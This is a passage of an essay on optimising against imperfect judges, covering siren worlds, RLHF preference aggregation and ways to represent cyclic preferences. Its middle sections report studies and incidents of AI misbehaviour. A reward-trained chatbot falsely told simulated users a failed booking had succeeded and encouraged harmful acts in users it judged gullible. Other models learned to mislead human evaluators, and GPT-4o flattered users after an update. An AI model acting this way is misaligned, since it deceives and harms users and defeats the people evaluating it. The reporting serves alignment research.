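In the same post, Armstrong argues against judging each option by the lowest score that any candidate function gives it, instead of averaging the scores. That rule could give up an unlimited amount of value for a tiny chance of improving the worst case. He argues that anyone with a good reason for caution can include it in the average as a penalty. A commenter replied that a driver crossing a minefield laid by an enemy should plan for the worst arrangement of mines, not an average one. The same seems true of a siren world designed by an evil AI.

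In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski, another AI researcher, doubts that averaging can solve the problem, because the average of several slightly wrong utility functions is itself slightly wrong. An AI maximising the average could sacrifice everything that counts towards the true function if enough of the others scored higher as a result. Without further assumptions, the true function is guaranteed to have any influence only if it has more than half the weight. Demski finds quantilizers appealing because they allow stronger optimisation only as people become more certain about the goal.

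Armstrong replied that the losses would be limited if the true function falls steeply whenever something essential is missing, and if the AI knows this. They agreed that the extra information helps but may not solve the problem completely. When a reader later asked whether siren worlds were still an argument against optimising or mainly showed the need for careful modelling, Armstrong largely agreed with the second view. But Armstrong added that there might be "some residual effects", so optimising less might still be useful.

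### More judges

Asking more people is another natural precaution. If each judge's score is the true value plus an error, averaging the scores lets some of the errors cancel out. Suppose there are *n* judges, each error has variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

(*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²)/*n*² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

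As *n* grows, this falls towards ρσ². If σ² is 1 and ρ is 0.3, the error variance is 1 for one judge, 0.37 for ten and 0.31 for a hundred. It never falls below 0.3, so a thousand such judges are only slightly more accurate than three independent ones.

Suppose a hundred of these judges replace the inspector in the numerical example, where one world in a million is a siren, and the sirens fool every judge. The ordinary worlds that score above 4 now have an average true value of 3.3 instead of 2.2, because fewer reach that score by luck. But only a tenth as many ordinary worlds score above 4, while the number of sirens stays the same. Sirens therefore rise from 0.04% to 0.4% of the worlds above 4, which is still few enough that pooling improves the average result there. Above 6, they rise from 8% to 93%, so a world with a very high score is now probably a siren.

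Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes. If each siren had an independent one-in-two chance of fooling each judge, only about one in a thousand would get past ten judges who all had to approve. But a search for worlds that the whole panel likes will tend to find sirens that exploit the mistakes its members have in common.

### When the judges want different things

Judges can also disagree because they have different preferences, without any of them being mistaken. This matters for chatbots, which commonly learn from many people at once through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a program fits a single utility function to their choices, and the developers train the chatbot to score highly on it. The program usually assumes that people choose A over B with probability

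1/(1 + *e*^(*u*(B) − *u*(A))),

so the bigger the difference in utility, the more reliably they choose the better answer.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what this method learns when people's choices depend on hidden context, meaning something missing from the data, such as who is judging. They proved that, given unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the method ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option wins against the others.

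The Borda count is equivalent to the points system that failed to settle the housemates' choice between a concert, dinner and a film. If the program were trained on their choices, it would give all three options the same utility, so the model would no longer show the cycle in their preferences even though nobody had resolved it.

The same thing can happen with one person whose preferences change. Ruth's morning and night ratings put her three options in opposite orders, so the result depends on when somebody asks her. If half her comparisons come from each time of day and they aren't labelled by time, the program will rate all three options equally. If 60% come from the night, it will rank her phone first.

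The Borda count can also overlook how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the information is worth −1 to 80% of users and +20 to the other 20%. Its average value is 3.2, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to omit it. More data of the same kind won't fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility.

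The method recovers that ranking if the hidden differences act like independent random noise with the same distribution for every option. That may be a fair approximation for small differences in taste, but not for siren worlds, where the errors are much larger than usual and all in the same direction.

A majority can lose out too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that training of this kind may leave a large group dissatisfied, erase rare but important preferences and reward people for strategic answers. Suppose three judges rank A first, B second and C third, while two rank B first, C second and A third. With two points for first place and one for second, B beats A by seven points to six, even though most judges rank A first. If those three pretend to like B least, A wins with six points to C's five and B's four.

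The best option overall can also lose if it is nobody's favourite. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives an example in which the strategy with the highest total utility never comes first on any query, so the Borda count does not select it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of utilities for each answer instead of a single number, so that disagreement shows up as a wide range. They tested this on comparisons in which half the judgements were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, the standard method preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. A cautious version, which scored each answer near the bottom of its range, did so 13% of the time and was almost as accurate about helpfulness on harmless prompts. This worked because the two kinds of judgement disagreed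 about the harmful answers. A siren world that impressed every judge would produce no disagreement, so even the cautious version would give it a high score.

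## Has training AI systems on human approval produced the same effect?

If developers train a chatbot on people's approval and approval rises, that alone is weak evidence of the effect, because the chatbot may simply have improved. The evidence is stronger if approval rises while a separate measure of quality, such as the share of correct answers, stalls or falls. This would be a small-scale version of a marketing world. A siren would also have to do great harm and hide it from the people who approve.

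Several experiments and at least one public incident show the marketing effect, though the best-known experiment with human judges has drawn serious criticism. None has produced a true siren, and the nearest case used simulated people.

### Pleasing an imperfect copy of the judge

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model scores a chatbot's answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when developers optimise too hard for those scores in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the cost of human judgements, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models to predict its labels. They then optimised a chatbot's answers against a small model and tracked the gold model's scores.

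They used two methods. Best-of-*n* generates *n* answers and keeps the one the small model scores highest, while reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the chatbot itself. With both, the gold score rose and then fell, although the small model's score kept rising. Let *d* be the distance from the chatbot's original behaviour (the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ). The gain in gold score fitted these curves:

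best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α reflects the early gains and β the later damage. The first curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at *d* = *e*^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on searches of up to 60,000.

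Random errors that follow a bell curve would only have slowed the gains, so they don't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike any the small model had learned from, for which its predictions became unreliable. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem.

The study has one large gap, which it acknowledges. The gold model is the standard of quality, so an answer that fooled the gold model would count as a good answer. The experiment therefore shows that a system can exploit a poor copy of a judge, but not whether it would also fool the judge.

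Later work has mostly confirmed the rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that have no separate reward model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) collected new comparisons and retrained the reward model over four rounds. This reduced over-optimisation a lot, especially when they kept all the earlier data, but a small amount remained.

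The main revision came from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), who proved in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that in their model the best achievable gain grows only as √log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by only about 40%. Their experiments, which used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, fitted this well. The safe amount of optimisation grows with the logarithm of the data, which also gives a rule for when to stop. But Aouad's team and Wolf's also used gold models in place of people, so their results have the same gap.

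### Did training make chatbots better at misleading people?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 people to judge answers about long passages and 10 students to judge computer programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, earned more for correct judgements, and didn't know whether the model had been trained on human approval.

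The training rewards came from sources other than these judges' approval. For the passages, the researchers used either a general reward model, based on preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site, or one based on people's judgements of similar answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests.

| | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
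|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Passages, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The answers barely became more accurate. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. They also wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the judges' tests. One program passed all of those tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easy to spot.

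Judges also became more confident in some of their mistakes. For questions about passages, they accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence, while for programs the increase was mainly at 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues call these results preliminary, and their payment scheme discouraged judges from saying they were unsure.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this study but ended up criticising it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They noticed that their trained model nearly always chose the same letter, whatever the question. The code had cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the passages. When they fixed both problems, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

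Cutting the passages again while keeping the newer model removed most of that improvement, so access to the passages mattered. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which suggests the original pattern also depended on the older model or the way it was prompted. Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. They found less severe cuts in the programming task and doubt that these explain most of the effect there.

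*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that many developers cut long texts, and that people with limited time can't check every answer against a long document either. The second point is somewhat persuasive, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces the effect.

The more plausible reading is that the effect depends on whether the model can find the right answer. If it can't, and its judge can't check the answer, training can improve little except how convincing the answer sounds. If it can, giving the right answer may be the easiest way to convince the judge. At least for an ordinary reading test, this gives some support to the commenter on Armstrong's post who thought that good things come together.

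*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that after a model was trained on human approval, more than 80% of its answers received the top satisfaction rating, but it used more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language.

### Targeting the people who can be swayed

Unlike paid judges, a chatbot's users tell it about themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot would learn to use this information in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small chatbot with ordinary safety training, had other language models play its users, and repeatedly retrained it on the conversations that received especially good or bad ratings.

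In one setting, simulated users told the chatbot about something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs. Some rewarded encouragement and the others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while still advising everyone else properly. It identified them from clues in the users' descriptions, for instance that someone was gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, and the exact clue didn't matter much.

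In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system failed. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the chatbot began talking users out of their trips.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change, and they showed no difference when only 2% of users were open to influence. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Williams and colleagues also saw harmful behaviour increase when they repeated the training on another family of models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

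This experiment comes closer to a siren than the others because it combines serious harm, high approval and checks that fail to detect the problem. But the researchers chose situations where bad conduct would get good ratings, and no real people took part. The experiment shows what training can do if some users rate bad conduct highly, but not how common such users are or how strongly real ones would respond.

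### Chatbots trained on real users' reactions

Meta has tried a milder version on real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users would react to a reply with a heart. They then trained three chatbots with rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving the heart prediction no weight in one, a little in another and more in the third. Each answered at least a million messages from the public.

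| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes over and over to someone who was still talking. Only about one in a thousand replies gets a heart, so even the 28% rise involves few people. The helpfulness score also came from a reward model based on paid judges' preferences, so in part, the training raised one kind of approval while lowering another.

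A much more public case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) in check.

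The updated model flattered people and also reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it wrote.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the positive results. It completed the release on 25 April, decided by the 27th that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on the 28th.

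The trial with users was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had trained the model to improve. The experts noticed something that didn't show up in the ratings, but OpenAI gave their doubts less weight. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so it is unknown exactly how much the ratings contributed to the problem.

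### Do people prefer flattery that is bad for them?

The strongest recent measurements come from a study that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, they tested 11 chatbots, partly on 2,000 posts from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the chatbots sided with the poster 51% of the time. The chatbots also endorsed 47% of a separate set of potentially harmful actions, including lying and forging signatures.

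According to press reports, the chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, argues that the difference should be 49 percentage points. If so, the chatbots endorsed the actions nearly 90% of the time, compared with 39% for people.

The study then tested how flattery affects people. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot, according to KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026). Across the experiments, a single flattering exchange made people up to 28% less willing to apologise or put things right. Yet the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) shows that they rated the flattering chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again.

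Approval clearly diverged from benefit here, provided the people who apologised less really did owe an apology. The study shows that training on approval would reward flattery, but not that such training made these chatbots flatter people, because it tested finished products. In HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), Jurafsky says that users know chatbots flatter them but don't realise the flattery is making them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. So users have some distrust of the flattery but misjudge its effect.

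A smaller experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart supports the same conclusion. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, reports that 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or a popular chatbot with its usual settings. They liked the agreeable one more but felt they learned more from the challenging one. The popular chatbot had much the same effects as the agreeable one.

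Approval may also be a less definite target than these studies assume. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent judges from a set of ratings used for this kind of training, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of the prompts (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*). Chatbots may therefore be learning partly from passing reactions that people wouldn't stand by.

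### The distance from a siren world

The searches in these experiments were tiny compared with the one Armstrong imagined. Picking the best of 60,000 answers is about as selective as making 16 yes-or-no choices, whereas finding a world as rare as one in 10¹²⁰ would take about 400. Reinforcement learning can go further because each step builds on the last, but Han and colleagues, for example, deliberately kept their chatbots close to the original model. So these results can't settle what a far larger search would find.

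The harms were also mostly detectable afterwards. Wen and colleagues had the correct answers, Williams and colleagues could read the conversations, and OpenAI saw the problem within days. This is partly because researchers can show that approval and quality have diverged only if they can measure quality. They would miss a harm that nobody could detect, so their failure to find one is weak evidence that it couldn't happen.

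People in these studies were approving single replies or short conversations, and OpenAI could restore the old model in about a day. Armstrong's inspector approves an entire world and may have no way to go back.

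## How can preferences that contradict each other be represented?

Anyone who wants to write down an inspector's preferences before a search begins has to decide what to do with the ones that conflict. Ruth's three preferences for a free evening show how much depends on that decision. Suppose she can say how strong each one is. She prefers writing to friends with a strength of 3, friends to her phone with a strength of 2, and her phone to writing with a strength of 1. (In practice somebody would have to infer these strengths from what she says and does, which is a hard problem in itself.)

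If writing were 3 points better than friends and friends were 2 points better than the phone, writing would have to be 5 points better than the phone. Ruth rates the phone 1 point better than writing, which is 6 points away from what her other two preferences imply.

### Splitting the cycle in two

The simplest repair is to drop the weakest preference. Without the preference for the phone over writing, Ruth's ranking is writing, friends, phone.

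Another repair is least squares, which chooses the scores that minimize the sum of the squared differences between their gaps and the three strengths. It removes an error of 6 by taking 2 off each comparison.

| Comparison | Strength | Consistent part | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing over friends | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Friends over phone | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Phone over writing | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Writing now comes 1 unit above both friends and the phone, which tie.

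Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, showed that any set of comparisons splits in this way, known as the Hodge decomposition, into gaps between scores and a circular remainder that no scores can reproduce. The squares of the two parts add up to the square of the whole, so the size of the remainder shows how far to trust the ranking. For Ruth, the squares are 2 for the consistent part and 12 for the circular part, so about 86% of what she reported is circular, which is a reason not to rely on any ranking of her options.

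A ranking can be sound overall even if its details are unreliable. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, gourmets may disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all of them prefer any of the second three foods to any of the first three.

The two repairs rank friends and the phone differently, which would matter if a power cut stopped Ruth from writing. Dropping the weakest link ranks seeing friends above the phone. Least squares ranks them equally, although Ruth reported preferring friends by 2, because it also counts indirect evidence. She prefers writing to friends by 3 and the phone to writing by 1, which suggests that she prefers the phone to friends by 4. With three options, least squares gives the direct comparison twice the weight of the indirect one, so the difference between friends and the phone is (2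 × 2 − 4)/3 = 0. If her preference for writing over friends were any stronger, least squares would rank the phone above friends, even though she still preferred friends when comparing the two directly.

A third repair minimises the total absolute size of the corrections instead of the sum of their squares. Jiang and colleagues discuss it because a few extreme values distort it less. In Ruth's case, the corrections add up to 6 however they are divided among the three comparisons, as long as each one weakens the preference it applies to, so all six possible rankings fit equally well. Choosing a repair therefore requires a judgement about what Ruth wants, and the strengths of her three preferences don't determine which judgement is right.

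### Treating the cycle as noise

Many researchers assume that people have a consistent ranking and sometimes slip. The formula that chatbot developers use for human choices, in which a bigger gap in utility makes the better choice more likely, is the Bradley–Terry model. The Boltzmann model extends it to any number of options. The probability of choosing option *c* is proportional to

*e*^(β*U*(*c*)),

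where *U* is the expected utility and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. With β at 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best option.

Bradley–Terry is a random utility model. In these models, each option's total is a fixed score plus an independent random amount that changes with each choice, and the person picks the option with the highest total. Ruth's scores could put writing first and the phone last, and she would still pick up the phone on some evenings by chance. The method keeps a complete ranking and allows for lapses, but it discards any pattern in them.

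That makes it testable. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses a condition that every such model must meet. If someone picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they must pick A over C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. A cycle can appear by chance in a few choices, but it can't persist over many.

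Suppose Ruth faces each pair on the same number of evenings, and the strengths of her preferences are the utility gaps in the Bradley–Terry formula. The table shows how often she would make each choice, alongside the best prediction from a single set of scores.

| Choice | Ruth | Best Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| Writing over friends | 95% | 60% |
| Friends over phone | 88% | 53% |
| Phone over writing | 73% | 38% |

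Ruth's choices are very predictable, but the model treats them as almost random. It also ranks friends slightly above the phone, while least squares ranks them equally. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) explains that fitting Bradley–Terry to wins and losses does not cleanly recover the consistent part of the comparisons. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a Bradley–Terry reward model did no better than random guessing on cyclic preferences.

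Chawla and colleagues applied their test to seven language models, which compared every pair in lists of 50 items under several wordings and in both orders. In nearly every case the cycles were too strong for any random utility model. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, one model chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete.

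*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that people often depart from the best choice in systematic ways, as when the wording of a question changes their answer. A model that treats Ruth's lapses as random slips leaves out the fact that they happen late at night and near her phone.

### The closest consistent ordering

In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) look for the ranking that makes a person's choices seem least mistaken. For each choice, they count how many of the available options a candidate ranking places above the one the person picked. If the person picked the option ranked second of ten, the count is 1, and if they picked the one ranked last, it is 9. They add up these counts, weighted by how often each choice occurs, and keep the ranking with the lowest total.

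If we treat the strengths of Ruth's preferences as numbers of evenings, she chose writing over friends three times, friends over the phone twice, and the phone over writing once. Ranking writing first, friends second and the phone third conflicts with one of these six choices, while each of the other five rankings conflicts with at least two. When people choose only between pairs, the method picks the ranking that reverses the least total weight, so here it reverses her weakest preference, the phone over writing.

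The method keeps a complete ranking and measures how much behaviour the ranking fails to explain. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that it recovers a person's true preferences under a wide range of models of random error. It discards whichever choices are in the minority, so it fails when mistakes are frequent. Suppose Ruth had faced the choice between her phone and writing on three evenings instead of one, and had chosen the phone each time. The closest ranking would then be phone, writing, friends, although the only change was how often she was tempted.

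Finding the best ordering of this kind from pairwise comparisons can also be slow. Jiang and colleagues note that the problem is computationally intractable in general, whereas least squares is easy to compute. Twenty options have more than two quintillion possible rankings.

### Keeping only what choice never contradicts

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, leave conflicts unresolved. They count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. To apply this to Ruth, we also need to know what she would choose from all three options. If she would choose writing, then she never chooses friends when she could write, and never chooses the phone when she could see friends, so writing still ranks above friends and friends above the phone. Writing and the phone are then incomparable, because she chooses each of them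 at least once when the other is available.

If Ruth would choose the phone from all three options, her preferences for the phone over writing and for writing over friends remain instead. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no cycle can remain if the choices cover every possible menu. Ruth's cycle remains if we know only her choices from the three pairs.

They also prove that no other rule makes more comparisons without sometimes overruling a choice. But never overruling a choice is also the method's weakness, because a single lapse can erase a comparison that hundreds of other choices support. If Ruth once skips writing to go to a friend's birthday, the method no longer ranks writing above friends.

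Bernheim and Rangel's rule can even rank two options in the opposite order from the closest ordering. In an example from Apesteguia and Ballester, someone very often chooses *x* over *y* and *y* over *z*. On rare occasions they choose *z* over *x*, and *y* when all three are available. The closest ordering is *x*, *y*, *z*, but Bernheim and Rangel's rule puts *z* above *x* because the person never chose *x* when *z* was available.

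The comparisons that survive need not form a partial ordering, which is a ranking that can have gaps but must be transitive. In Ruth's case writing beats friends and friends beat the phone, but writing does not beat the phone. Making the ranking transitive means leaving more comparisons open. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, proves that turning a cycle into a partial ordering requires leaving at least two of its comparisons open. If Ruth kept two of hers, transitivity would reverse the third, so a partial ordering that reverses none of her preferences can keep only one.

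### When the inconsistency is only apparent

Sometimes preferences seem to contradict each other because of how the options are described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dinner guest who takes no fruit when only one apple is left, but takes the apple if there is also an orange. A visitor would rather stay at a friend's for tea than go home, but leaves in a hurry when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Both violate a standard consistency condition, that removing an option the person wouldn't pick should not change what they choose. Yet both have good reasons, since the guest is too polite to take the last piece of fruit and the visitor has learned something about the friend.

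Bernheim and Rangel suggest deciding which details belong in the description of an option by imagining that somebody else makes the choice on the person's behalf. Details that would stay the same, such as the colour of a car, are part of the option, while those that would change, such as the time of the decision or which option is the default, are conditions of choosing. Ruth would be just as exhausted if a friend planned her evening, so "writing while exhausted" is a separate option from writing while rested. But the phone in her hand couldn't tempt the friend, so it is a condition of choosing, and if it changes Ruth's choice, her preferences really do contradict each other.

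The test works less well for the dinner guest. Taking the last apple is rude only if the guest is the one who takes it, yet wanting to avoid rudeness is a good reason to leave it. Bernheim and Rangel accept that different analysts will draw the line in different places.

They also allow an analyst to ignore choices that are poor guides to a person's welfare, but they don't think choices alone can show which ones those are. Suppose someone decides one way in advance and the other way when the moment comes. Some would trust the earlier decision because it was free of temptation, while others would trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them.

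### Subagents that vote

Ruth can also be represented as a group of subagents, each with a consistent ranking. Twelve are enough to reproduce her cycle.

| Number of subagents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Writing | Friends | Phone |
| 4 | Phone | Writing | Friends |
| 3 | Friends | Phone | Writing |

Writing beats friends by nine votes to three, friends beat the phone by eight to four, and the phone beats writing by seven to five. The leads of 6, 4 and 2 are proportional to the strengths of Ruth's preferences. The housemates' paradox can therefore occur within one person.

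The method preserves the cycle and explains it, but the result depends on how the subagents vote. If the option with the most first places wins, Ruth writes. If the subagents instead eliminate the option with the fewest first places and vote again, they drop the friends option, its three supporters switch to the phone, and the phone beats writing by seven to five. With two points for a first place and one for a second, writing gets 14 points and the others 11 each. That matches the least-squares result, and Jiang and colleagues show that least squares extends this points system to incomplete data.

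No voting rule is ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof by Steedman and Krause that no method of combining separate rankings into a single complete and transitive ranking satisfies all four of a set of plausible conditions. Somebody also has to decide how many votes each side of Ruth gets. Armstrong's proposal to weight a person's preferences and combine them has the same difficulty.

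A more modest approach relies only on unanimity. *Value Learning for Irrational Toy Models* (orthonormal, 2017) describes an imaginary agent with three rankings. The agent takes an action if at least two of the rankings put it first, and otherwise acts at random. Such an agent can make circular choices. The post suggests that a program learning the agent's values should at least never bring about one outcome when it could bring about another that all three rankings prefer. That rule is hard to object to, but it can't help Ruth choose, because her subagents disagree about every pair.

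Instead of voting, the subagents could take turns, with the one in charge picked at random. Chawla and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the choices of their language models, and it often predicted those choices better than a single ranking did. For the runaway car, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 in one language model to 4.9 in another, and was 2.6 in a set of human answers. But the language model with 4.9 also had about four rankings when it judged which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. At most one of those rankings can be right, so several rankings in someone's choices may reflect different mistakes as well as different values.

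Taking turns also can't produce every cycle. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of Ruth's three preferences, so the probabilities of her three choices can add up to at most 200%, but the 95%, 88% and 73% in the earlier example add up to 256%. Subagents could produce those probabilities only if whose turn it is depended on the options in front of Ruth.

Even when this kind of model fits, the subagents may be impossible to identify. If Ruth chose each option half the time in every pair, she might have two subagents with opposite rankings or six, one for each possible ranking. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a result showing that choices between pairs cannot identify such hidden types and that rankings of three or more options are necessary.

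### Models that keep the cycle

Some recent models for training chatbots represent cycles directly. Zhang and colleagues give each option a list of numbers in place of a single score. In the simplest version, A has the numbers (*a*₁, *a*₂), B has (*b*₁, *b*₂), and the strength of the preference for A over B is

*a*₁*b*₂ − *a*₂*b*₁.

Ruth's strengths fit exactly if writing is (1, 0), friends are (−2, 3) and the phone is (0, −1). If every option had the same second number, the formula would reduce to a difference between scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

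This version can fail when one option is preferred to every option in a cycle. Suppose Ruth would rather have a free weekend in Rome than any of her three options. If we add twice the numbers for writing, the numbers for friends and three times the numbers for the phone, we get (0, 0). The strengths of her preferences for Rome over writing, friends and the phone, multiplied by 2, 1 and 3 respectively, must therefore add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that longer lists of numbers can represent such an option, but that no fixed length works for every cycle.

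Their solution is to add an ordinary score to the circular formula, so that Rome can have a high score. Jiang and colleagues made the same split into consistent and circular parts. The combined formula improved accuracy on a standard test by 1.23% in one small language model, so cycles may not matter much for ordinary chatbot answers. Okahara and colleagues built a statistical version that also estimates the probability that a coherent ranking exists, and tried it on records of dominance contests between animals.

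These models can preserve every comparison, but recording a cycle doesn't settle which option to choose. A common answer is to choose by lottery, with probabilities set so that no rival option wins more than half the time on average. In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium. If each option's chance of winning is its share of the votes among Ruth's twelve subagents, the lottery gives the phone a probability of one half, writing one third and friends one sixth. The phone comes up most often because its probability depends on the strength of the preference between writing and friends, which is the strongest of the three preferences. Ruth would therefore spend half her evenings on her phone, even though it is the option she least wants to want.

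### Values with no common scale

Ruth has a preference between any two of her options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people sometimes have none, because their values can't all be measured on one scale. They imagine someone choosing between a democratic country, where they would be at severe risk of poverty, and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither country without finding them equally good. A slightly higher salary in one country may well not settle the choice, as it would if the two were exactly equal.

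A utility function gives each option a single number, so it must rank one option above another or rate them equal. It can't represent incomplete preferences, where a person does neither. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximations. They suggest keeping a separate score for each value, or giving each option a range of scores. With ranges, one option is better than another only if the bottom of its range is above the top of the other's. If Ruth put writing at 5 to 8 and friends at 4 to 6, she would have no preference between them because the ranges overlap.

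Another proposal models a decision in three stages. The person judges the options by each value separately, combines those judgements as far as possible, and then acts on the result, which may still have gaps. Unlike a single number, this model preserves the reasons behind a choice, but it doesn't determine how to act when a gap remains.

One objection is that people have to act anyway. The person choosing between countries will end up living in one of them. Eckersley, who also favours leaving some comparisons open, observes that a system for allocating doctors' time has to trade length of life against quality of life at some rate, whether or not anyone states it. If so, it seems better to write the rate down where people can criticise it.

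But choosing one option doesn't show that it was better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Isaac Levi's view that people can decide without resolving the conflict between their values. Robert Nozick thought that people assign weights to reasons as they decide, rather than discovering weights that already exist. If so, an exchange rate between values inferred from one decision may not have existed beforehand and may not apply to the next.

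The reply is stronger when there are many decisions. Suppose Ruth has no preference between an evening with friends and either two or three hours of writing, and a system may swap any option for another that isn't worse. It could swap three hours of writing for the evening, and then the evening for two hours of writing. Each swap is permissible, but she ends up with an hour less of writing. The system can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up, but it then has to keep track of its past choices. Eckersley's other suggestions for incomparable options include doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and searching for something clearly better, but he admits that none of them is ideal.

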